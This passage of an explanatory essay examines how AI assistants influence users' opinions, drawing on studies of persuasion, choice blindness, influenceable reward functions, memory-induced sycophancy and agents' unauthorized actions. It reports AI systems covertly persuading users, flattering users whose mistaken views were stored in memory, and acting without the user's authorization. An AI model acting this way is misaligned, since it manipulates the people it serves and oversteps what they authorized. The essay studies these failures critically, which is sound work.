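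The person in the earlier example has six considerations in favour of a policy and four against, and answers from one drawn at random. Balls in an urn can represent these considerations. After each answer, the drawn ball goes back with another of the same kind, to reflect how the conversation that follows makes that kind of reason easier to recall. The chance that the first answer is "for" is still 60 per cent. The chance that the second is "for" is 7/11 (64 per cent) if the first was, and 6/11 (55 per cent) if it was not. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the share in favour less, and that share settles at a level that differs from person to person.

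Across many people, the long-run share follows what statisticians call a Beta(6,4) distribution, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. The chance that it ends up below one half is the same as the chance of at least six heads in nine tosses of a coin:

P(share < ½) = (84 + 36 + 9 + 1) / 512 = 130/512 ≈ 0.25

About a quarter of these identical users end with a majority of considerations against the policy. Early answers affect the outcome most. A user whose first answer was "for" has a 17 per cent chance of ending with a majority against, compared with 38 per cent for a user whose first answer was "against".

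Suppose an assistant learns each person's long-run share and always predicts the answer that person gives more often. The table shows how often it would be right if each answer added no balls, one ball or several.

| Considerations added after each answer | Users who end with a majority against | Accuracy of the assistant's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 25% | 65% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
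| 4 | 35% | 74% |

The assistant predicts people better the more its conversations influence them. A test at the end would correctly show that users differ and that a personalized model beats one that makes the same prediction for everybody. But the users did not differ before they used the assistant, so accurate predictions would not show that it had discovered opinions they already held. To find out whether it had, a developer could randomly vary the first question each user gets and check whether their answers still depend on it months later.

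The model exaggerates in some ways, because people forget things and hear about taxes from other sources. Nothing in the model pushes opinions towards either side, so the average share in favour stays at 60 per cent however far individuals drift apart. Most experiments on AI influence measure whether a group's average moves in a direction the researchers chose, so they would miss this kind of drift.

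### Writing with a biased assistant

There is good evidence that a system's output changes the user's next response, which is one step in the loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer 33 per cent of the time when the system disagreed and 0.3 per cent of the time when it agreed. But this was a quick perceptual judgement, and people had some reason to think the system might be right.

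*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI system's writing suggestions affect people's opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Those who saw suggestions were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue the side the suggestions favored in their sentences.

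The suggestions also affected people's answers in a survey after the task. Of those who wrote with the favourable model, 45 per cent said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. The two models shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Only 10 per cent of those who probably agreed with the model, and 30 per cent of those who probably disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

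New arguments may explain part of the shift, but Jakesch and colleagues doubt they explain all of it, because the model affected people's writing from the first sentence instead of gradually. People with no firm view may also infer one from what they have just written. Participants gave their opinions in the same session, so the experiment cannot show how long the change lasted.

A detail of the set-up is more relevant to personalization than the main result. In early trials, when a writer argued strongly against the model's assigned side, the model began to continue the writer's argument. The researchers had to add a hidden instruction to stop this. An ordinary writing assistant has no such instruction, so it may tend to supply more reasons for whatever the user has begun to say, much as the urn gains a ball of the kind just drawn.

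*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, where one might expect firmer opinions. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, and suggestions changed attitudes more than the same kind of argument presented as finished text. This supports the idea that writing something yourself helps change your mind.

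### Persuasion and how long it lasts

AI systems have larger effects when their task is to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI models moved people about 14 points towards the assigned side, and elite competitive debaters moved them about 8.

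The AI models' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. A model limited to the length and speed of human messages made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. We would expect this if people answer from whatever considerations are in their heads, since a model that makes 37 claims will usually have supplied most of those considerations. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

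Most of the persuasive effect wears off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A change in people's stated opinions may also not change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

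In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a particular subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied something closer to everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot, let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these users' views had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations.

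One reason was that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never encountered the subject. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. Part of the tenfold difference may be due to timing, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the hidden one's up to eight weeks later. But among users whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's.

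This is strong evidence that a company would struggle to change many people's politics by slipping arguments into unrelated conversations. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because a user who keeps asking about the library tax gives the assistant a chance to influence their view each time. The chatbot also argued against what users thought, while a personalized assistant is more likely to reinforce what they have just said. People may be less likely to notice or resist that. Velez and colleagues found that users noticed the hidden arguments to some extent and were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot afterwards. None of these studies measured how much an assistant changes a person's views by agreeing with them for months.

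### Defending answers one did not give

An assistant can also influence people by telling them what they think. Researchers test this in choice blindness experiments, where they secretly alter people's answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, participants did not notice 91 per cent of the changes. The study also shows that a standard test would reveal little about such errors. When the researcher reversed 10 per cent of the preferences used to train a model, its accuracy at predicting which response people preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

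People may be careless about AI responses because they have no stake in them. They are more attentive to their political views, but still miss many changes to the answers they gave. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people at a Swedish university rate 12 policy statements on a tablet. The software then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read their answers aloud, and the other half also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers.

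When participants rated the same policies a week later, their views had shifted towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had explained their supposed opinions, and a second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. An assistant that says "You told me you were against the library tax. What worries you about it?" is asking for much the same kind of explanation. If its record is wrong, giving that explanation could help shift the user's opinion to match it.

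Other results suggest limits to this effect. An experiment with photographs of faces, which Strandberg and colleagues cite, found a change in preferences soon afterwards but none after a week. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, when people missed a change to one of their answers, their later answer on a memory questionnaire moved towards the altered one 68 per cent of the time. They changed only 19 per cent of their unaltered answers. But people probably miss changes more often on questions they care less about, which would make the effect look larger than it is. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* found that most people who missed a change could still reproduce their original rating, so accepting a false answer doesn't necessarily erase the real one.

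The most striking result, a shift in how people were willing to vote, did not replicate. Before a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to put them in the opposing political camp, then showed them a summary of their views. People detected at most 22 per cent of the changes, and some became more open to voting for the other side. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried this in Argentina shortly before a presidential election. None of the 56 people they met in person switched candidates. About 3,100 others took part online. They missed 55 per cent of the altered answers, then read that a complex algorithm had placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. Five per cent changed their voting intention, compared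 with 3.9 per cent of people whose answers were not altered, a difference that could be due to chance.

The Argentine election was highly polarized, and some participants said strong feelings kept them from voting for the other party. It seems people can accept a false record of their view on a policy without giving up a political loyalty. Online participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they didn't ask to change them. So a user's lukewarm "yes, that's right" may be a sign that the record is wrong.

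### Reward functions that a system can change

If a system can change what people want, its designers have to decide whether it should serve the wants they had before the change or the ones they have afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyse this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the paper with the example of Alice and her diet.

The usual mathematical model of an AI system uses a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. Carroll and colleagues replace this with R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can affect θ as well as the situation, so the same action may score well by the person's later standards and badly by their earlier ones.

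In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see any, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. The total becomes positive at the third step, so a system that maximizes the total of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The table shows what happens under other rules.

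| Whose judgement counts | What the system does | General cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Bob at the end | Converts him, even with only one step to go | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | Blocks later changes of mind, including good ones |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve his views |
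| Every Bob he could become | Leaves him alone | May rule out doing anything useful |

Serving people's earlier preferences looks safest here only because Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when he met the system, it would have kept him one, and pulled him back if he began to have doubts. Serving earlier preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

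A system that optimizes only for its next action has less incentive to change people for later gain, but it can still choose clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later. Carroll and colleagues also liken standard training on human feedback to the rule that favours Bob at the end, since people judge a response after it has influenced them. This would help explain why such training can encourage flattery.

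The mathematics cannot determine which rule is right. The same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and many people would want the teacher to carry on. The two cases differ in how the change came about and whether it was for the better, which the scores don't measure.

Constructed opinions make the choice even harder. Bob has a definite view before the system acts, so "Bob at the start" refers to a specific view, but the library user's first answer depends on whether the conversation began with buses or bills. If θ includes whatever is on the user's mind at the time, a system that serves the user's initial preferences is serving preferences shaped by how the first conversation happened to begin.

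### Targeting the process

Kanwal and Tran, whose four layers of preference came up earlier, propose a different kind of target called Constructive Alignment. They accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and call preventing it "an implausible goal". They propose instead that a system should aim to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, while meeting conditions on how the person's preferences develop. The preferences should stay coherent, the person should endorse the result on reflection, factual errors should not grow, the system's influence should stay within limits, and the system should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

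The condition about facts works well in Bob's case, since a system could not convert him without giving him false beliefs. It works much less well for the library user, because it limits false beliefs but doesn't cover true things people never hear.

Coherence can conflict with keeping a person's options open. Kanwal and Tran measure incoherence by how strongly the layers of a person's preferences favor different actions, and they cap the total over time. The 1987 teacher would be more coherent after forgetting about either schools or the size of government. An assistant could cause this by never mentioning one of them, and the score would improve just as if the teacher had thought the conflict through.

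As a check on this, reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the rule that favours Bob at the end, because Kanwal and Tran define it by the person's preferences at the end of the period. A converted Bob would endorse his conversion. The Swedish experiments also suggest that a person's explanation of why they hold a view is weak evidence that they reached it themselves.

That makes the limit on influence an important safeguard. The formula requires a person's expected preferences under the system, E_π[θ_t], to stay close to their expected preferences under some baseline, E_π₀[θ_t]. This would catch a chatbot that pushed everyone towards basic income. But it would miss the loop in the urn model if θ is the share of considerations in favour. The expected share is 60 per cent with or without reinforcement, so the measured influence is zero, even though a quarter of users end up on the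 other side. A better measure would compare the whole distribution of outcomes, or the outcomes of similar users whose first conversations differed.

Someone also has to choose the baseline and decide how much influence is too much. Kanwal and Tran leave these choices open and say their conditions are "not uniquely correct". They suggest the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor, and they accept that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Those are reasonable exceptions, but they let whoever sets the baseline decide which of a user's preferences need correcting. If developers choose, they are judging their own product. Users have a better claim to decide, though the system may already have influenced what they find acceptable.

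Outside auditors could check some of this without knowing what any user really thinks. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so auditors could send the same prompts repeatedly and look for changes in the answers. To detect a loop, they would need to send the same question from accounts with different histories and see whether an account that once complained about taxes gets a different description of the library plan than the others do.

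An assistant cannot avoid influencing the user's opinion by staying neutral, because any question brings something to mind. Even giving both sides equal time influences the opinion. In the urn model, suppose the assistant responds to every answer by mentioning one new reason for the policy and one against. After ten answers there are 16 reasons in favour and 14 against, so the share in favour has fallen from 60 to 53 per cent, and it will keep moving towards 50. To preserve the user's original balance, the assistant would have to mention reasons for and against in a ratio of six to four, so it would already need to know the balance it was trying to discover.

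## What happens when an answer is stored in memory

To carry a user's opinion into later conversations, an assistant has to keep a note of it, and the note is usually much shorter than what the user said. Suppose that in June an assistant mentions the federal deficit to a less emphatic version of the 1987 teacher and asks whether the government should spend less on services. The teacher answers, "I'm leaning towards cuts today. Government has got too big, though I'd worry about the schools." In July, the teacher asks the assistant to compare two candidates. The table shows what a memory system could do with the remark in the meantime.

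| Step | What the system has | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Leaning towards spending cuts today" | The question, the mention of the deficit, and the worry about schools |
| Storage | "Favours spending cuts" | The hedge and the date |
| Summary | "Fiscally conservative" | The fact that this rests on one remark about one subject |
| Retrieval | The same two words, now in the prompt for the July request | Any sign that the teacher might disagree |
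| Reply | A comparison that presents the small-government candidate as the better match | The teacher's chance to object, unless the reply mentions the note |

No single step has to be badly wrong. "Favours spending cuts" is a fair summary of "leaning towards spending cuts today", and a person taking notes might write the same.

### How a remark becomes a trait

Real systems lose information in similar ways. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, on simulated conversations. In one conversation, a mother agrees with the assistant that prompt nappy changes matter for a baby's skin, but plays down the harm of a short delay. Mem0 stored that the user is a busy mother who thinks it is okay to delay a change if the baby isn't upset. The note left out her concession and the assistant's advice. When a model with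 this note was asked what another mother should do, it switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

A memory system can avoid this loss. MemOS dates its notes, and its notes on a conversation about taking coins from a father's jar included both the user's view that this was harmless and the user's concession that other people's belongings deserve respect.

Systems that rewrite their own notes can lose more information each time. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic drift, in which an agent gradually distorts facts by summarizing them repeatedly. The paper proposes a framework for controlling drift and does not measure how fast it happens, but small losses add up quickly. If each rewriting kept the word "leaning" 90 per cent of the time, the word would survive ten rewritings only about 35 per cent of the time. A system that works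 only from its last summary cannot restore the word once it is lost. It could avoid this by going back to the original conversation each time.

There is better evidence about what happens when an agent first writes something down. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested sixteen models in two open-source personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which keep their own notes on users. A simulated user makes a dubious claim, for instance that throwing belongings away is never right. The agent then starts a new conversation with only its notes and answers three neutral questions. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the notes presented the claim as more authoritative than the user had, and in 25 per cent they omitted that it was only the user's claim. Agents saved the claim in roughly 40 per cent of runs, so most saved claims seem to have gained authority, although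 the researchers measured saving and authority differently.

Some of these cases are not distortions. In a quarter of the tasks the user presents the claim as a procedure for future work, so an agent that saves it as a procedure has recorded it correctly. What the agents saved also depended somewhat on how settled the claim sounded. Hermes-Agent saved 74 per cent of claims presented as a note the user had written, but only 23 per cent of those presented as a passing opinion. OpenClaw saved 7 per cent of passing opinions. These agents would probably not have saved the teacher's remark, which is the right result.

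A stored note may appear in almost any later conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usually add a fixed set of stored memories to each new conversation. Other systems search for relevant memories instead, but *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that these systems return memories even when none is relevant to the question.

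### Memory and sycophancy

Like preference fine-tuning, memory can make a model more sycophantic. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chats from 38 American students, who made an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

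| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with the user's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the chats it came from. The profile cannot have contained more information about the user, so the cause must be either what the summary left out or how the researchers presented the profile. Jain and colleagues suspect the presentation, because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the response. Their other results also suggest this: adding unrelated conversations with no information about the user made Gemini 9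 points more sycophantic, and how well a model understood the user's personality made no significant difference. They built the profiles with a simple prompt, so commercial memory systems may behave differently.

Bensal and colleagues can separate the two explanations with their benchmark, MIST. A simulated user insists on a mistaken view and the assistant tries to correct it. A model then answers a question on which that view leads to the wrong answer. Sycophancy is the share of questions that the model got right with no context but now answers in line with the user's mistake. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 6.1 per cent of the time when given the whole conversation and 41 per cent when given Mem0's notes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1.6 and 40.2 per cent. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.5 to 4.3 per cent. Memory seems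 to matter most on questions that leave room for judgement, and questions of opinion leave the most room.

To find the cause, the researchers varied both the content and the prompt that introduced it. These are the rates of sycophancy on moral questions:

| What the model saw | With the memory system's usual prompt | With a minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted notes | 31.2% | 27.7% |
| The full conversation | 21.4% | 12.6% |

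Replacing the extracted notes with the conversation lowers sycophancy by 10 to 15 points, while changing the prompt lowers it by 4 to 9. These figures support Bensal and colleagues' claim that extraction is the main cause, though the prompt's effect is about half as large. A model that reads a remark under the heading of memories about the user may take the heading as a hint to agree.

The notes' brevity alone does not explain the sycophancy. Summaries of the whole conversation led to less sycophancy than extracted notes at every length the researchers tried, and shorter summaries were not consistently worse. When they replaced Mem0's notes with similarly short summaries that kept both the user's claims and the assistant's replies, GPT-5.2's sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41 to 12.8 per cent. Its score on a separate test of remembering facts rose slightly, from 73.6 to 75.7 per cent.

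Newer models rely on users' dubious claims less often, but they still do so more when the agent has saved the claim to memory. Mao and colleagues counted a failure when an answer in the new conversation relied on the dubious claim. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 15.2 per cent with GPT-6-Sol. Across the newest models from four developers, the rate was 16.8 per cent when the agent had not saved the claim and 40.8 per cent when it had.

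That comparison may exaggerate the effect of saving, since an agent that finds a claim convincing is more likely both to save it and to agree with it later. In a more informative experiment with one model, MiniMax-M3, a strong instruction not to save such claims reduced saving from 22.8 to 14.2 per cent of runs and failures from 35.3 to 29.3 per cent. Given how often the model failed with and without a saved claim, the drop in saving would explain only about 2 points of the 6-point fall in failures. The new conversation starts with only the notes, so the rest of the improvement probably came from more cautious wording in the notes that remained. The notes also gave a claim extra authority in fewer runs (23.5 per cent, down from 34.1).

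### Outdated, irrelevant or never settled

A stored view can mislead an assistant for different reasons, and fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, replacing an old entry with a newer one can make a passing answer look like the teacher's current view.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Using an outdated view | The teacher has changed sides for good, but the assistant still relies on the May answer | Replace the old entry |
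| Using a view where it is irrelevant | The teacher asks how inflation is measured, and the assistant slants its explanation towards spending cuts | Keep the entry but leave it out of this reply |
| Treating a passing answer as a lasting trait | The teacher has no settled view, but the assistant records one | Do not record a position |

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use outdated views. Simulated users change a preference during a long conversation, and the model later has to apply the current one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the old preference in 16 per cent of cases when it could see the whole conversation, compared with 41 per cent using the memory system Mem0 and 49 per cent using another, LightMem. With Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, 61 to 62 per cent of all errors in three memory systems occurred after the system had retrieved what the model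 needed.

Several benchmarks test whether models use memories where they are irrelevant, including *BenchPreS*, with its example of the joke in a letter to a court. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models ready-made lists of memories about a user. The median failure rate was 53 per cent on questions where memories from another part of the user's life should have played no role, and 97.8 per cent on questions that called for an objective answer but touched on something the user believed. GPT-5.2 did best, with failure rates of 4 and 59 per cent. These figures are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that would trigger them and counted a failure if any of three responses was bad. They are more useful for comparing models. Hu and colleagues, who also penalized assistants for repeatedly bringing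 up the same personal details, found that adding memory lowered older models' scores by 26 to 61 per cent.

MIST and the other sycophancy tests belong here too. A user's beliefs about nappies are irrelevant to what another mother should do, however firmly or recently the user stated them. Benchmarks favour questions like this because they have a right answer, so researchers can count mistakes. The question of how much the government should spend has no such answer. Someone has to ask the teacher again to find out whether a note about the teacher is correct.

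None of these benchmarks tests whether a system turns a passing answer into a trait. Mao and colleagues come closest, since they vary how settled a claim sounds and check whether the note preserves this. But they count the agent as failing when it relies on a dubious claim, whatever the user's attitude to the claim. An agent would fail in the same way with a user who had refused to throw anything out for twenty years, even though its note about that user would be accurate.

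Jain and colleagues checked with real people by having models guess participants' political views from their chats. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least partly accurate according to 71 per cent of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4's according to 45 per cent. But people readily accept descriptions of themselves, as the PRISM participants did with their old statements, and these participants judged the guesses only once. A better test would have people discuss the same issue with an assistant several times over some months, starting each conversation from a different subject. The researchers could then see whether the system's notes predicted each person's next answer and which people would keep changing their answers.

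### A record that keeps the doubt

A memory system could store much more of what the teacher said. After the conversations in May and June, a full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the government spend less on services? |
| User's words | 12 May: "We need more, not less." 9 June: "I'm leaning towards cuts today. Government has got too big, though I'd worry about the schools." |
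| What prompted them | May: the user was describing shortages at work. June: the assistant had mentioned the deficit |
| Occasions | Two, a month apart, starting from different subjects |
| Considerations | Schools and the size of government, both from the user; the deficit, from the assistant |
| Confidence | High that the user cares about schools, low that the user favours cuts |
| Review | Delete after a year unless the user raises the subject again |

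Nobody seems to have tested a record like this, but some evidence supports parts of it. The summaries that kept both sides of a conversation reduced sycophancy more than any other change Bensal and colleagues tried with Mem0.

Another of their experiments shows why the record has to identify who raised each consideration. Mem0 mostly ignores the assistant's messages, so the researchers relabelled them as the user's. This halved sycophancy on moral questions, but the notes now attributed the assistant's arguments to the user. One simulated user had argued that a man should end a relationship by text message. The new note included this view, but also listed as the user's belief that people should break up in person. This would be a serious error in a record of someone's opinions, because the user would look torn when it was the assistant who had disagreed with them.

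#### When an entry should expire

For the review date, Lam and colleagues adopt a formula that makes a memory less relevant over time:

w(Δτ) = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Here Δτ is the time since the system last retrieved the memory, η sets how quickly relevance fades, and κ sets the shape of the decline. The system deletes or archives an entry when w falls below a threshold. For example, with η at 90 days, κ at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, an unused entry lasts 62 days.

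The clock restarts whenever the system retrieves the entry. If that happens every two weeks, w never falls below 0.86 and the entry never expires, even if the teacher hasn't mentioned the subject since June. Restarting the clock this way makes sense for a gluten allergy, where frequent use suggests the entry is worth keeping. For an opinion, the clock should start when the user last expressed it, preferably without the assistant bringing it up.

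An expiry date also helps only when a person's opinion has really changed. Zaller and Feldman concluded that nearly all the change in survey answers is random, and a random answer is no more reliable on the day the person gives it than a year later. The number and variety of occasions on which the person has given an answer are a better safeguard against storing a random one.

#### How much a new answer should count

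In 1987, about one in four people switched sides on government services within a month. Suppose that of every 25 who switched, 5 had changed their minds and will keep their new view, while the other 20 have evenly balanced reasons and could answer either way next time. A system that replaces the old answer with the new one would then record a real change in only 5 of those 25 cases.

| Times the person has given the new answer | People still giving it every time | Share who really changed their minds |
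|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20% |
| 2 | 15 | 33% |
| 3 | 10 | 50% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 67% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a system should change its confidence gradually when answers are unreliable. The answers must also come from separate conversations, or one remark about the deficit could produce all four.

A memory system should give more weight to better evidence, so it has reason to update at once when a user says "I've read the budget and I was wrong about this". Memory systems already handle this fairly well. In MIST, sycophancy on moral questions with Mem0 was 6.9 per cent when simulated users accepted the assistant's correction and 42.1 per cent when they held on to their mistake.

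Mao and colleagues tried a cruder kind of weighting by telling the agent to treat every stored note as unverified. With MiniMax-M3 in Hermes-Agent, this reduced the failure rate on questions about the same subject from 36.3 to 27.8 per cent. The rate was higher when the user took back the claim in conversation (33.6 per cent) or asked the agent to correct its notes (30.3 per cent). But discounting every note also discounts the reliable ones. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate, its performance dropped by 13 to 21 points on tasks that needed personalization. If each entry had its own confidence level, the system could discount the teacher's view of public spending without also discounting the fact that the user is a teacher.

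#### What a fuller record costs

A longer record gives the model more to misread. With Mem0 as its memory system, Qwen3-8B applied the right preference 53 per cent of the time when Mem0 retrieved only the updated preference, but 26 per cent when it also retrieved the old one. Keeping both the teacher's May and June answers would deliberately create the same difficulty. Larger models cope better, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 78 per cent of the time when given the whole conversation. The record could also help by stating that neither answer replaces the other.

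The privacy risk is harder to reduce. The entry "Favours spending cuts" reveals a political leaning. The full record adds dated quotations, problems at the teacher's workplace and an account of what makes the teacher waver, which would help anyone who wanted to change the teacher's vote. The full record also gives the assistant more personal material to bring up in conversations where it doesn't belong. In PersistBench, memories about a user's education inappropriately affected answers to health questions in 61 per cent of cases.

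Retrieving a detailed record less often is also not enough to make it safe. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only memories close in meaning to the question. The strictest setting cut failures caused by unrelated memories from 50 per cent to zero, but it raised the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories from 20 to 97 per cent.

For most opinions, the full record is probably not worth keeping. A user who mentions public spending once may never need the assistant to know their view, and it is safest to store nothing. The record makes more sense for subjects the user keeps returning to, or for a decision they have asked the assistant to help with over several weeks. Even then, users should be able to see their own words and not just the system's conclusion, because the choice blindness experiments found that people sometimes adopt a false record of their views.

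Even a system with little storage space could write a better note than "favours spending cuts". It could write "9 June, after talk of the deficit: leaning towards cuts, worried about schools", which is only ten words longer and keeps the date, the preceding topic, the user's uncertainty and the opposing consideration.

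## When to act on a stated view and when to ask again

A user's statement can be evidence about the user or an instruction that authorizes the assistant to act. "Government has got too big" is evidence, while "Cancel my newspaper subscription" is an instruction, which binds the assistant even if the user decided a second ago. Similarly, a waiter brings the soup a diner ordered on a whim without first checking that the diner has a lasting preference for it.

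An instruction can be poor evidence of the user's own view. Someone who asks for a letter opposing the library tax may be helping a neighbour or preparing for a debate. An assistant may also have good evidence of a user's preference but no authority to act on it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* that "a preference does not imply authorization", and give the example of a user who dislikes sales pitches but has never told the assistant to turn them down.

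Their experiments suggest that AI agents often miss this. In their test conversations, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without checking. The user accepts the proposal in one version and ignores it in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask in the second. Four lightweight models got both versions right in at most 23 per cent of pairs when using various memory systems, and in at most 14 per cent with the whole conversation in view. Two complete personal agents also kept notes of ignored proposals, and recorded 86 to 100 per cent of them as confirmed information or facts about the user.

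Chen and colleagues then added a ledger recording who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The agent had to check this ledger before any consequential action. With one memory system, this cut the rate of unauthorized actions from 30 to 9 per cent for one model and from 44 to 8 per cent for another. Stronger models may need less help, but a record of someone's opinion should probably still include what, if anything, they have asked the assistant to do about it.

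### A letter, a donation and a vote

Suppose the user with mixed views on the library tax says, "Write the letter opposing the plan." They favoured the plan in four of six earlier conversations, but the assistant should write the letter anyway. The user asked for it, can read it before it is sent, and doesn't have to agree with what they said earlier. But the instruction covers only writing that letter, not sending it, writing another one next month or listing the user as an opponent of the plan.

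A donation is less clear. If the user says "Give $50 to a good charity" and the memory profile contains "cares about schools", the user has authorized a gift but left the choice of charity open. The assistant can reasonably use the note to find an education charity, but it should show the user its choice before paying, because someone who cares about schools may prefer to give to a hospital. In *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT*, Hodges (2025) describes a simpler case, in which the agent had no opinion to infer. Hodges told it to give $50 to a named politician, and it found the donation page, selected the amount and handed back control when the form required personal details. If a user has never mentioned giving money, the assistant has no authorization to donate on the basis of "cares about schools", even if it is 99 per cent sure that the user would approve.

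Using a stored opinion to vote for the user is the hardest case to defend. Bollero (2026), in *Que la IA no vote por ti* ("Don't let AI vote for you"), argues that people should not be able to hand over voting to AI. People do delegate some votes, such as shareholder votes. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Clarifies Advisers’ Options for Handling Client Proxy Votes*, American regulators said on 2 December 2026 that investment advisers don't have to take on their clients' votes. An adviser and client can agree to leave the votes unused or to have the adviser abstain. The adviser's authority to vote comes from their agreement, however well the adviser can guess the client's views.

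An assistant with only a stored opinion has no such agreement, and it could not even make a good guess from this user's conflicting answers.

### The ask-or-act rule

Many instructions leave gaps, like the choice of charity, and the assistant must either fill them from memory or ask. Suppose the stored view is right with probability p. Acting rightly gains b, acting wrongly costs c, and asking costs a in time and annoyance. Acting on the stored view is then worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. If asking always reveals the right answer, it is worth b − a. Asking is therefore better when

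(1 − p)(b + c) > a

The table uses p = 0.6, b = 1 and a = 0.5.

| Cost of acting wrongly (c) | Value of acting | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | Act |
| 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 | Ask |

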